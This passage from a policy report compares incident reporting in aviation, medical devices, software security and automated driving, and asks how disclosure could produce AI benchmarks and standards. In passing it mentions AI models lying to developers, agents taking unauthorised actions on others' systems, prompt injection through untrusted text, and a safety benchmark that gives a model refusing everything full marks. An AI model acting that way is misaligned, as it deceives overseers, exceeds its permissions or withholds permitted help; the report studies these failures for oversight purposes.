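The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts six weeks after the collision. In January 2026 it issued an interim rule with restrictions around the airport, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB's recommendations in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* include an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters.

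The NTSB also wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. It had recommended this before the collision, but the FAA had not acted. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that leaders in Congress agreed in principle on a requirement on November 17, 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it and negotiations over military aircraft were continuing.

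### Infusion pumps: from reports to guidance

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients and doctors can also report these problems. The FDA publishes the reports, without patients' names, in a database called MAUDE.

The FDA received about 56,000 reports on infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* says they included more than 500 deaths. Companies recalled pumps 87 times in those five years. In 14 of the recalls, the FDA judged the fault reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

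At first the FDA dealt with each problem separately. But the same problems kept returning, so its staff looked for patterns across all the manufacturers. They found that faults were common in the software, the controls and display, and the mechanical or electrical parts. In one software fault, called a "key bounce", a pump sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The reported problems had often looked like mistakes by nurses, but the pumps' design had made those mistakes likely.

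In April 2010 the FDA announced its first action against a whole class of devices, infusion pumps. It published draft guidance asking manufacturers for more engineering information and for tests in the setting where people would use the pump, such as a hospital or a home. It also offered to check manufacturers' software and helped develop model software safety requirements that any of them could use.

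The final guidance followed in December 2014. It recommends that each manufacturer submit a "safety assurance case", a structured argument that links each hazard to a design feature and to evidence that the feature works. In 2010 the FDA had said it intended to make its recommendations, or a reasonable equivalent, compulsory. But the notice in the Federal Register (2014) says the final guidance is not binding.

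Manufacturers still had a strong reason to follow it, because they need FDA clearance to sell most new pumps. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a trial of safety cases in 30 applications. More pumps gained clearance and fewer manufacturers withdrew their applications, although manufacturers took longer to answer the FDA's questions. The agency also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and reports that their results improved. These are the FDA's measures of its own programme, and none of them covers injuries to patients.

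The effect on formal standards is harder to trace. The FDA worked with the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices and held a summit on infusion pumps in October 2010. AAMI published guidance on safety cases in 2014. The main international standard for the pumps, IEC 60601-2-24, dates from 1998 and had a new edition in 2012. The timing is consistent with the reports having had an influence, but standards bodies also revise standards routinely.

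### What the FDA's database leaves out

Many medical device failures are never reported to the FDA. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals. Since 1991, Congress has required hospitals to report device-related deaths and serious injuries, but staff still have to recognise that a device was at fault and take the time to report it.

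The reports also don't include how much the pumps were used. The FDA's white paper cites an estimate of more than two million infusion pumps in US healthcare in 2006, or roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. But nobody knows how many infusions those pumps delivered, or whether one manufacturer's pumps ran for more hours than another's. The FDA warns that the database cannot be used to calculate failure rates or compare devices.

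For about 20 years, the public database also lacked reports that the FDA had. From 1999 the agency let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to an internal database instead. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought the staplers far safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

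### Software flaws: from a number to a test

When someone finds a security flaw in software, it can receive a public number under a system called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number lets the finder, the software company and its customers know they mean the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, launched CVE in 1999 with government support. Hundreds of approved organisations, including many software companies, now assign the numbers and publish a short record of each flaw.

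A second list, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), groups the flaws by the type of mistake that caused them. One type is letting a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which can allow an attacker to overwrite whatever is stored next to it. This mistake has caused thousands of the numbered flaws in unrelated products.

MITRE uses these types to publish a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. For the 2025 list, it analysed 39,080 records from the year to June 2025, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). MITRE counted the flaws of each type and averaged their severity scores. It put both figures on a scale from 0 (the lowest value for any type) to 1 (the highest), then multiplied them together and by 100.

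Suppose the number of flaws per type runs from 1 to 5,001 and the average severity from 4 to 9. A type with 1,001 flaws and an average severity of 8 gets 0.2 for frequency and 0.8 for severity, so its score is 16. A type with 2,501 flaws and an average severity of 6 gets 0.5 and 0.4, so its score is 20. The more common type ranks higher even though its flaws are less severe on average. A very severe weakness that people have rarely found would score close to zero.

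Much of the work is labelling the records correctly. MITRE set aside 9,468 of them, about a quarter, because their labels looked too vague or possibly wrong. It used a language model to suggest better labels and asked the 281 organisations that had published these records to check them, but they responded on only 26 per cent of the records. One organisation, which had published 1,884 of these records, had often given a flaw both a precise label and a broader one. This counted the flaw twice and noticeably affected the ranking until MITRE removed the broader labels.

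The ranking has the same exposure problem as the FDA's data, since it does not account for how much code exists or where researchers have looked. MITRE partly makes up for this with a separate top ten of weakness types, based only on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited (MITRE, *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology*, 2025).

The weakness types also inform coding standards, which tell programmers what to avoid. The CERT C standard from Carnegie Mellon University links many of its rules to CWE entries. The MISRA C rules began in the car industry and were written mainly for safety. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a project in which a researcher ran MISRA checkers on security test cases to see which rules also help with security.

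Those test cases came from the Juliet test suite, which the US National Security Agency built to assess tools that search code for flaws, as NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* explains. *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* (Boland and Black, 2012) describes cases for 181 CWE entries. Each case is a page or two of code with one deliberate flaw, and most come with similar code that lacks the flaw. A good tool flags only the flawed code, so a tool that flags everything fails on the versions without flaws. *RealHarm*, the chatbot benchmark described earlier, pairs harmful conversations with corrected ones for the same reason.

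Juliet is part of a larger public collection at NIST. By January 2025, the collection had more than 450,000 flawed programs in five languages, covering over 150 classes of weakness, according to NIST (2025). Researchers use the collection to compare tools. In 2013, for example, Gabriel Díaz and Juan Ramón Bermejo ran nine tools on two of its test suites.

A test suite still needs maintenance after its release. When NIST published version 1.3 of Juliet, it also listed the suite's remaining known problems. Juliet's test cases are also short and artificial, so a high score does not guarantee good results on real software. A tool that finds a flaw in a single page of code may miss the same flaw when it is spread across a large program.

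### Which features produced rules?

| | Aviation (ASRS) | Medical devices (FDA) | Software (CVE and CWE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the reports? | NASA sees everything; the public sees selected reports without names | The FDA sees everything; the public sees most reports | Anyone |
| What protects reporters? | Confidentiality; no fine or suspension for most accidental violations | A report is not an admission of fault | Nothing in the system itself; some companies promise not to sue |
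| Who analyses them? | NASA; the NTSB investigates accidents | The FDA, which is also the regulator | MITRE, NIST and outside researchers |
| Who can require a fix? | The FAA | The FDA | Usually nobody, apart from customers |
| What resulted? | The sterile cockpit rule; many small fixes | Guidance, inspections and recalls | Ranked lists, coding standards and test suites |

In every successful case, someone sorted failures from many organisations into common types. FAA staff found the same distractions at different airlines, the FDA found the same faults in different companies' pumps, and CWE labels classify software flaws in the same way. Before the Washington collision, however, reviewers examined events one at a time and asked who had broken a rule. The danger remained even though the reports, legal protection and a regulator with full powers were all in place.

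How binding the resulting rules were depended on the legal power of the organization that issued them. The FAA could turn its findings into law within months. The FDA's guidance was voluntary, but manufacturers needed the agency's approval to sell their pumps. MITRE has no such power, and companies still make mistakes that have been on its lists for years. The US government partly filled this gap in 2021, when its cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The order did not apply to private companies.

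Protection for reporters seems to matter most where nobody else would notice the failure. A pilot who nearly descends into a mountain can keep quiet, and the FAA's failed first programme suggests that many did. A broken pump leaves evidence and often an injured patient, so compulsory reporting can work better for medical devices, although the 1986 estimate shows how much it can still miss. Security researchers have a different motive for reporting, because they get credit for each numbered flaw.

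Public access to failure reports helped most in software, where outsiders could build tests without waiting for a regulator. It mattered less for the sterile cockpit rule, because the FAA could ask NASA for the reports it needed.

The comparison is also less encouraging than the list of results suggests, because regulators acted on cockpit distraction, infusion pumps and the helicopter route only after people had died. In all three cases the reports helped show what to change, but they may not have been enough on their own to make a regulator act. The software lists and tests did not need a disaster, but they were mostly optional.

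### Would the same features work for AI?

AI failures are often hard to reproduce, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. This is a serious obstacle to Juliet-style tests, but testers can partly overcome it by repeating the request. If a model fails one time in 20, 60 tries give a tester about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). If it fails one time in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 tries for the same chance. Repeating the request works only if the report gives the exact request and settings and the developer still has that version of the model.

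The 475 distractions reported to ASRS were numerous and varied enough to be persuasive without anyone recreating them. A body that collected short, confidential accounts from engineers who work with AI agents could look for patterns in the same way, but it would struggle to hide who had reported. NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from a huge industry, whereas only a few companies train the most powerful AI models, so a detailed account could easily identify both the company and the employee. The safe harbours that GovAI and others propose for AI developers would therefore have to protect people whose employers could guess their identity.

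The speed of change is a bigger problem for rules than for tests. The sterile cockpit rule took effect five years after ASRS opened, and the pump guidance took more than four and a half years to go from draft to final. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a rule about one model's faults would be out of date before it took effect. Software security handles the same problem by listing types of weakness separately from individual flaws. A company may fix a numbered flaw within days, but its type stays on the list, so testers can check for it in the next product. AI testers could likewise keep a list of failure types and test each new model for them with new cases.

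CWE already covers some AI failures. It has an entry for programs that pass untrusted text to a language model without proper safeguards, which lets an attacker insert instructions. A developer can often reduce that risk by changing the code around the model or limiting what an agent is allowed to do. Failures such as inventing facts or lying to the developer are harder to classify, because they come from the model's training and no programmer can trace them to a faulty line of code. Testers would have to group these failures by what the model did, and two that look alike might need different fixes.

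Rules about how people handle AI systems should last longer than rules about the models. The FAA restricted what pilots could do at the most dangerous moments of a flight, rather than trying to make them less distractible, and that rule has outlasted several generations of aircraft. A rule on isolating agents during tests, like the standard suggested earlier, would apply to future models as well as current ones.

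Someone would still need the power to impose such a rule. California's emergency office receives incident reports but cannot order a developer to fix a model. The European Commission's powers are closer to the FDA's. Under the AI Act, it can require developers to reduce a serious risk and can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

AI regulators could also avoid the measurement problem at Washington by deciding in advance what to count. For example, they could count unauthorised actions on someone else's system, many of which developers could record automatically. But reviewers dismissed hundreds of the encounters that the FAA's automatic system flagged, so a count would help only if a set number of cases required the regulator to investigate and publish its conclusions.

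## What has compulsory crash reporting produced for automated vehicles?

Automated driving has the longest record of compulsory failure reports of any AI application. California began collecting them in the 2010s, and the federal government followed in 2021. The reports have contributed to investigations and recalls, and researchers have used them to compare driverless cars with human drivers. They have not yet led to a national standard for how an automated car must drive.

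### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate but require the driver to pay attention throughout.

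NHTSA has amended the order three times. In August 2021 companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, describe a second amendment that allowed five days for less serious crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs until April 2028. It sets two deadlines:

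- **Five days.** This applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the car had an automated driving system, it also applies when any vehicle needs towing.
- **The 15th of the next month.** This applies to other crashes of automated driving systems that damage property. If the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, the company has to report the crash only if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit something.

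A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. Deadlines start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

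Consumer groups wanted the 2025 amendment to tighten the reporting rules instead of loosening them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that a tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. A car using driver assistance can now hit a barrier and be towed away without a report to NHTSA, if no airbag went off and nobody went to hospital.

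NHTSA reviewed the order again in the spring of 2026 and kept it unchanged. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that a report takes about two hours to prepare and that companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on the work, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### What outsiders can't see

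NHTSA publishes the reports on its website and updates them monthly, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Anyone turning a crash into a test would need all three. NHTSA sees the full reports, but federal law prevents it from sharing the confidential parts with anyone else, including state governments.

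The order doesn't require companies to report mileage either. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, counts 1,352 crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These figures mostly reflect where the companies operate.

In 2026, some commenters on the order asked for mileage data, near-miss reports or independent verification. NHTSA rejected all three. It said that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, that near-miss reports would add to the burden, and that verification would delay the first notice of a crash. NHTSA can request mileage once it opens an investigation, and it looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and drivers' complaints.

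These are reasonable answers for an agency looking for defects, but they leave the federal data without the mileage that a benchmark would need.

NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had labelled some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and some automated driving systems as driver assistance. Comparisons of carmakers' crash counts are also skewed, because companies whose cars transmit crash data learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints.

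### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging began.

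Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report in November. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than these penalties. It never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

Omitting the dragging made the injury appear to be mainly the fault of a human driver who fled, and hid a serious flaw in how Cruise's software behaved after a collision. A checkbox can record that a car struck a pedestrian, but a detail like the dragging usually appears only in the narrative, one of the fields that companies may ask to withhold from the public.

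### Why California gave up disengagement reports

For years California also required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement was when the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed or because safety required a human to take over. Companies also had to report their test miles, so people could rank them by miles per disengagement, and did.

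Ranking companies by miles per disengagement rewarded the wrong behaviour. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt, and they do so 100 times. The second tells its drivers to wait and see, and they take over ten times. The second company scores 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, even if their software is identical and the first company's tests are safer. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads.

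Companies that had moved from testing to full commercial service did not have to file these reports, so the measure did not cover the cars that carried the most passengers.

The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports mixed real faults with routine and precautionary takeovers. Some commenters on the draft rules had argued for a narrower measure that excluded takeovers irrelevant to safety, and the department adopted it.

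The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with some provisions phased in later. The main data requirements began 120 days after the effective date, which was in late August. Companies must now send the department monthly reports on:

- **System failures.** A test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
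- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and could not continue until someone drove or retrieved it.
- **Hard braking.** A test car slowed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Miles driven.** Companies that are testing give the figure for each car.

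The rule on hard braking is a good example of how to define a near miss. A computer can apply it to every car in the same way, and neither the company nor a reviewer has to judge whether an event was serious. Federal reviewers of the close calls near Washington's airport had no such definition. The figures still need interpretation, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing. The company must therefore also report what object the system identified as the reason for braking, including when it identified none.

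Companies have more discretion in reporting system failures than crashes, because someone has to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. The California DMV's rules limit this discretion by requiring companies to report a failure even if their simulations suggest that nothing bad would have happened.

Companies must also give the state their full federal crash reports, and must keep filing them in the same format if the federal government rescinds its order. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the department. These notices give the state a record of failures that does not depend on the company detecting them.

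### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, so researchers have to find it elsewhere. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage. By December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated vehicles.

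*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the best-known comparison, a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that covered the first 7.1 million of those miles. The researchers worked for Waymo, which paid for the study and supplied the mileage. But Waymo could not choose which crashes to include, because the order required it to report them to NHTSA. The law therefore limited selective disclosure of crashes, the numerator of the crash rate, but not of miles, the denominator.

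For comparison, the study used human crash rates from the places where Waymo operated, adjusted for the type of vehicle and road. A national average would have been misleading because robotaxis drive mostly on city streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile than on motorways.

It then had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. Suppose police records show two injury crashes per million miles, but the police never hear about a third of such crashes, so the true human rate is three. A driverless fleet with one injury crash per million miles would look 50 per cent safer on the police figures and 67 per cent safer on the corrected ones. The correction therefore affects the result considerably, and its size is an estimate.

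Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles for Waymo, compared with 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of about 80 per cent. The rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. The injury result is imprecise because it rests on about four crashes over 7.1 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. If crashes happen at random and the human rate is exactly right, four crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 50 to 95 per cent.

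A 2025 follow-up extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury fell by 96 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent relative to human drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features. This evidence is useful because people who file claims have a strong reason to report crashes.

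None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The data covered only about one million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the difference is a reason not to apply one company's results to another.

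*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. This lets it include every company that files reports, but the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections, while Company A's cars have 40, with six at intersections, and Company B's have 400, with 60 at intersections. Intersections account for 15 per cent of crashes for both companies, half the human share, yet B's cars crash at intersections twice as often as human drivers do.

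Dividing incidents by the wrong mileage can be more misleading than giving no rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million automated miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, close to the national rate for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. But as the paper warns, the incidents came from several jurisdictions while the miles came only from California, and the database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

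In 2024 a working group from universities, insurers and industry, including Waymo, published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist for such comparisons. Its 15 recommendations cover data quality and validity, transparency about methods, and careful interpretation of the results. The checklist is a voluntary reporting standard that came about because researchers were trying to make sense of disclosed data.

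### Did the reports lead to recalls?

The clearest case is a crash in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly briefing recounts that the DMV withdrew the company's permit after learning of the crash, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. The investigation found that a tiny rounding error had caused the software to falsely detect that the car was in the wrong place and shut down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. If the rule had covered only systems still running at the moment of impact, the company might not have had to report this crash.

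NHTSA also investigated Cruise over complaints of unnecessary hard braking and several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software. It is unclear from the briefing whether NHTSA learned of the collisions from the compulsory reports, so the reports' role in the recall is an inference. NHTSA states in its notice that the reports have "informed numerous" investigations of driver assistance, but it does not say there how many ended in a recall.

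The connection is even weaker for the most prominent recall of 2026. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its motorway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The federal order does not require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus without crashing. California's officials had a similar gap in their information before the new rules, and learned about stranded robotaxis from social media and the news.

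### Did they lead to rules?

Crash reports probably influenced California's rule on hard braking. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. The Assembly briefing mentions this figure and the Cruise investigation just before it describes the new rule, which suggests, but does not prove, that the reports helped officials choose what to measure.

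Many countries outside the US apply United Nations rules to their vehicles. The UN adopted its first regulation on automated driving, which covers lane keeping, in June 2020, a year before NHTSA's order, so crash reports made under the order cannot have shaped the original text. They may have influenced the UN's later work on a broader regulation, but that too would be an inference.

At the national level, NHTSA has so far made proposals and plans. In January 2025, its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. The agency now intends to define "behavioral competencies", or what an automated car must be able to do, with a test for each. According to the federal rulemaking agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable, and NHTSA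 will also choose metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

The planned requirements would be a true technical standard, similar to what supporters of AI transparency hope for. But the incidents Claims Journal describes as background to the plan involved construction zones, school buses and cars that got in the way of emergency crews. The public learned of many such incidents from witnesses and news coverage, and a crash report would capture them only if the car hit something. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants the requirements finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, seven and a half years after the agency first ordered companies to report their crashes.

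## Which AI standards and benchmarks have come from disclosure so far?

Disclosure has led to several AI benchmarks and reporting templates, but few of them grew out of developers' own reports of failure. Outside researchers published the face recognition errors that changed how people test those systems. One safety benchmark took risk categories from companies' rules for their users, and researchers wrote a template for better system cards because existing ones had gaps. Formal standards, which carry the most legal weight, seem to come more from committee negotiation than from these disclosures.

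### Face recognition

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The companies' documentation did not give accuracy figures for different groups of people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each photograph for sex and skin type and counted the systems' mistakes. The highest error rate among the three systems was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

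Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions of their systems. The paper also covered two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
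| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved quickly, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, still made about as many errors as the first three had before the audit. This suggests that naming companies made a difference, but the comparison is not controlled, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph to prepare for.

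NIST, the US standards institute, began testing face recognition in 2000 and reported differences by sex and age in 2002. In December 2019 its researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published a much larger study of demographic differences. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million government photographs of more than eight million people. For many algorithms, the rate of false matches, where the software mistakes two people for one, was 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others.

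NIST noted in its study that public debate often cited two earlier audits of software that guesses sex, which is a different task from recognising a face. NIST set out to measure comparable effects in face recognition. The audits therefore helped shape a government test, although NIST already had the testing programme, the photographs and some earlier findings.

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard for measuring and reporting differences in biometric performance between demographic groups. It covers the kind of comparison NIST had made. NIST's results probably influenced the standard, but the order of events alone does not prove that.

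In this case, disclosure contributed to a benchmark, a government test and probably a formal standard in about six years. But outsiders made the first disclosure, which they could do because anyone could buy access to the products and send them photographs. Outsiders have no such access to unreleased models or a developer's internal logs.

### Turning company policies into test questions

AIR-Bench 2024, the safety benchmark mentioned earlier, takes its risk categories from government regulations and from company policies on what users may not do with a model. Its creators collected the prohibited uses and merged overlapping ones into 314 categories.

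They then wrote 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, that ask a model to do something prohibited. If a policy bans writing fake product reviews, for example, a prompt might ask for ten five-star reviews of a kettle that nobody has tried. A second language model grades each answer, using instructions specific to the category. A refusal scores 1, an ambiguous answer 0.5 and a compliant answer 0. If a model refuses 12 of 18 prompts, gives two ambiguous answers and complies with four, it scores 13 out of 18, or 72 per cent, for that category.

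The benchmark could not exist in this form without the published policies, which describe what companies forbid but not what has gone wrong. A high score shows that a model refuses a wide range of prohibited requests, but a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get full marks.

*AILuminate* (2025) presents a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons keeps half of the roughly 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It grades a system by comparing its share of unsafe answers with that of a reference built from smaller open models. If 2 per cent of the reference's answers are unsafe, a system with 1 to 3 per cent unsafe answers earns a "good". The top grade requires that fewer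 than 0.1 per cent of answers be unsafe.

A working group chose the hazards for the AILuminate benchmark, and writers created the prompts. The paper cites the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but that is weak evidence that incident reports shaped the prompts. The benchmark is better evidence that companies can agree on a common test without first publishing their failures.

### Tests built from recorded cases

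The chatbot benchmark *RealHarm*, described earlier, is a clear example of a test built from recorded AI failures. Le Jeune and colleagues relied on public reports, not confidential filings from developers.

*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) is a much larger attempt to pair written rules with real cases, and one of its entries shows how the conversion can go wrong. The entry pairs a passage from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, with the model card for Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in late 2023. It describes the card as giving benchmark scores but little about safety testing, and labels the case a violation.

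The label is wrong. The passage comes from the law's opening findings, which explain why legislators wanted consistent reporting and impose no duty on anyone. The model also came out two years before SB 53 took effect. If a tester used this entry as an answer key, an AI system that understood the law would be marked wrong. One entry can't show how common such mistakes are, but it is a reason for someone to check each case before using it in a test.

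Incidents can also increase demand for testing without supplying any test questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the launch followed the Hugging Face breach, which had renewed calls for more realistic testing. The breach is unlikely to have caused the launch, though, because a programme like this probably takes months to prepare.

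### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for companies to describe how they follow the code. The first version had 39 questions in seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers under each company's name.

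Supporters hope that AI developers' transparency reports will contribute to standards. OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* argues that governments can combine and compare the reports, and that the reporting framework can inform standard setting. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 reports, and 25 had been submitted by the end of 2025.

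In an independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) found that the reports were hard to compare. They examined 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular systems, and one concentrated on specific models. Most reports did not make clear which safeguards were in use and which were only planned.

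The reports also contained few numbers. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had policies but gave little detail about how they removed personal information from training data. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and linked to their own documents instead.

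A stricter format would make the reports more useful to a standards committee, but fewer organisations might submit them. Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and participating companies objected. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report in the first round.

The OECD used feedback from the first round and a pilot to write version 2.0 of its reporting format, which it launched in May 2026. The new version has a simpler structure and separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI (OECD, 2026). Reporting has therefore improved the format, but it has not yet led to a technical standard for the systems themselves.

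By late November 2026, the register held another 35 reports from that year. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations had reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The newer participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and many small firms. Wider participation helps show how organisations use AI, but it adds less to what is known about testing the most powerful models, which only a few of these organisations build. The OECD states that it does not review or verify the reports.

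### STREAM: a template for reporting dangerous capabilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that developers' system cards often left out basic facts about tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, they wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard with 28 criteria and a three-page template.

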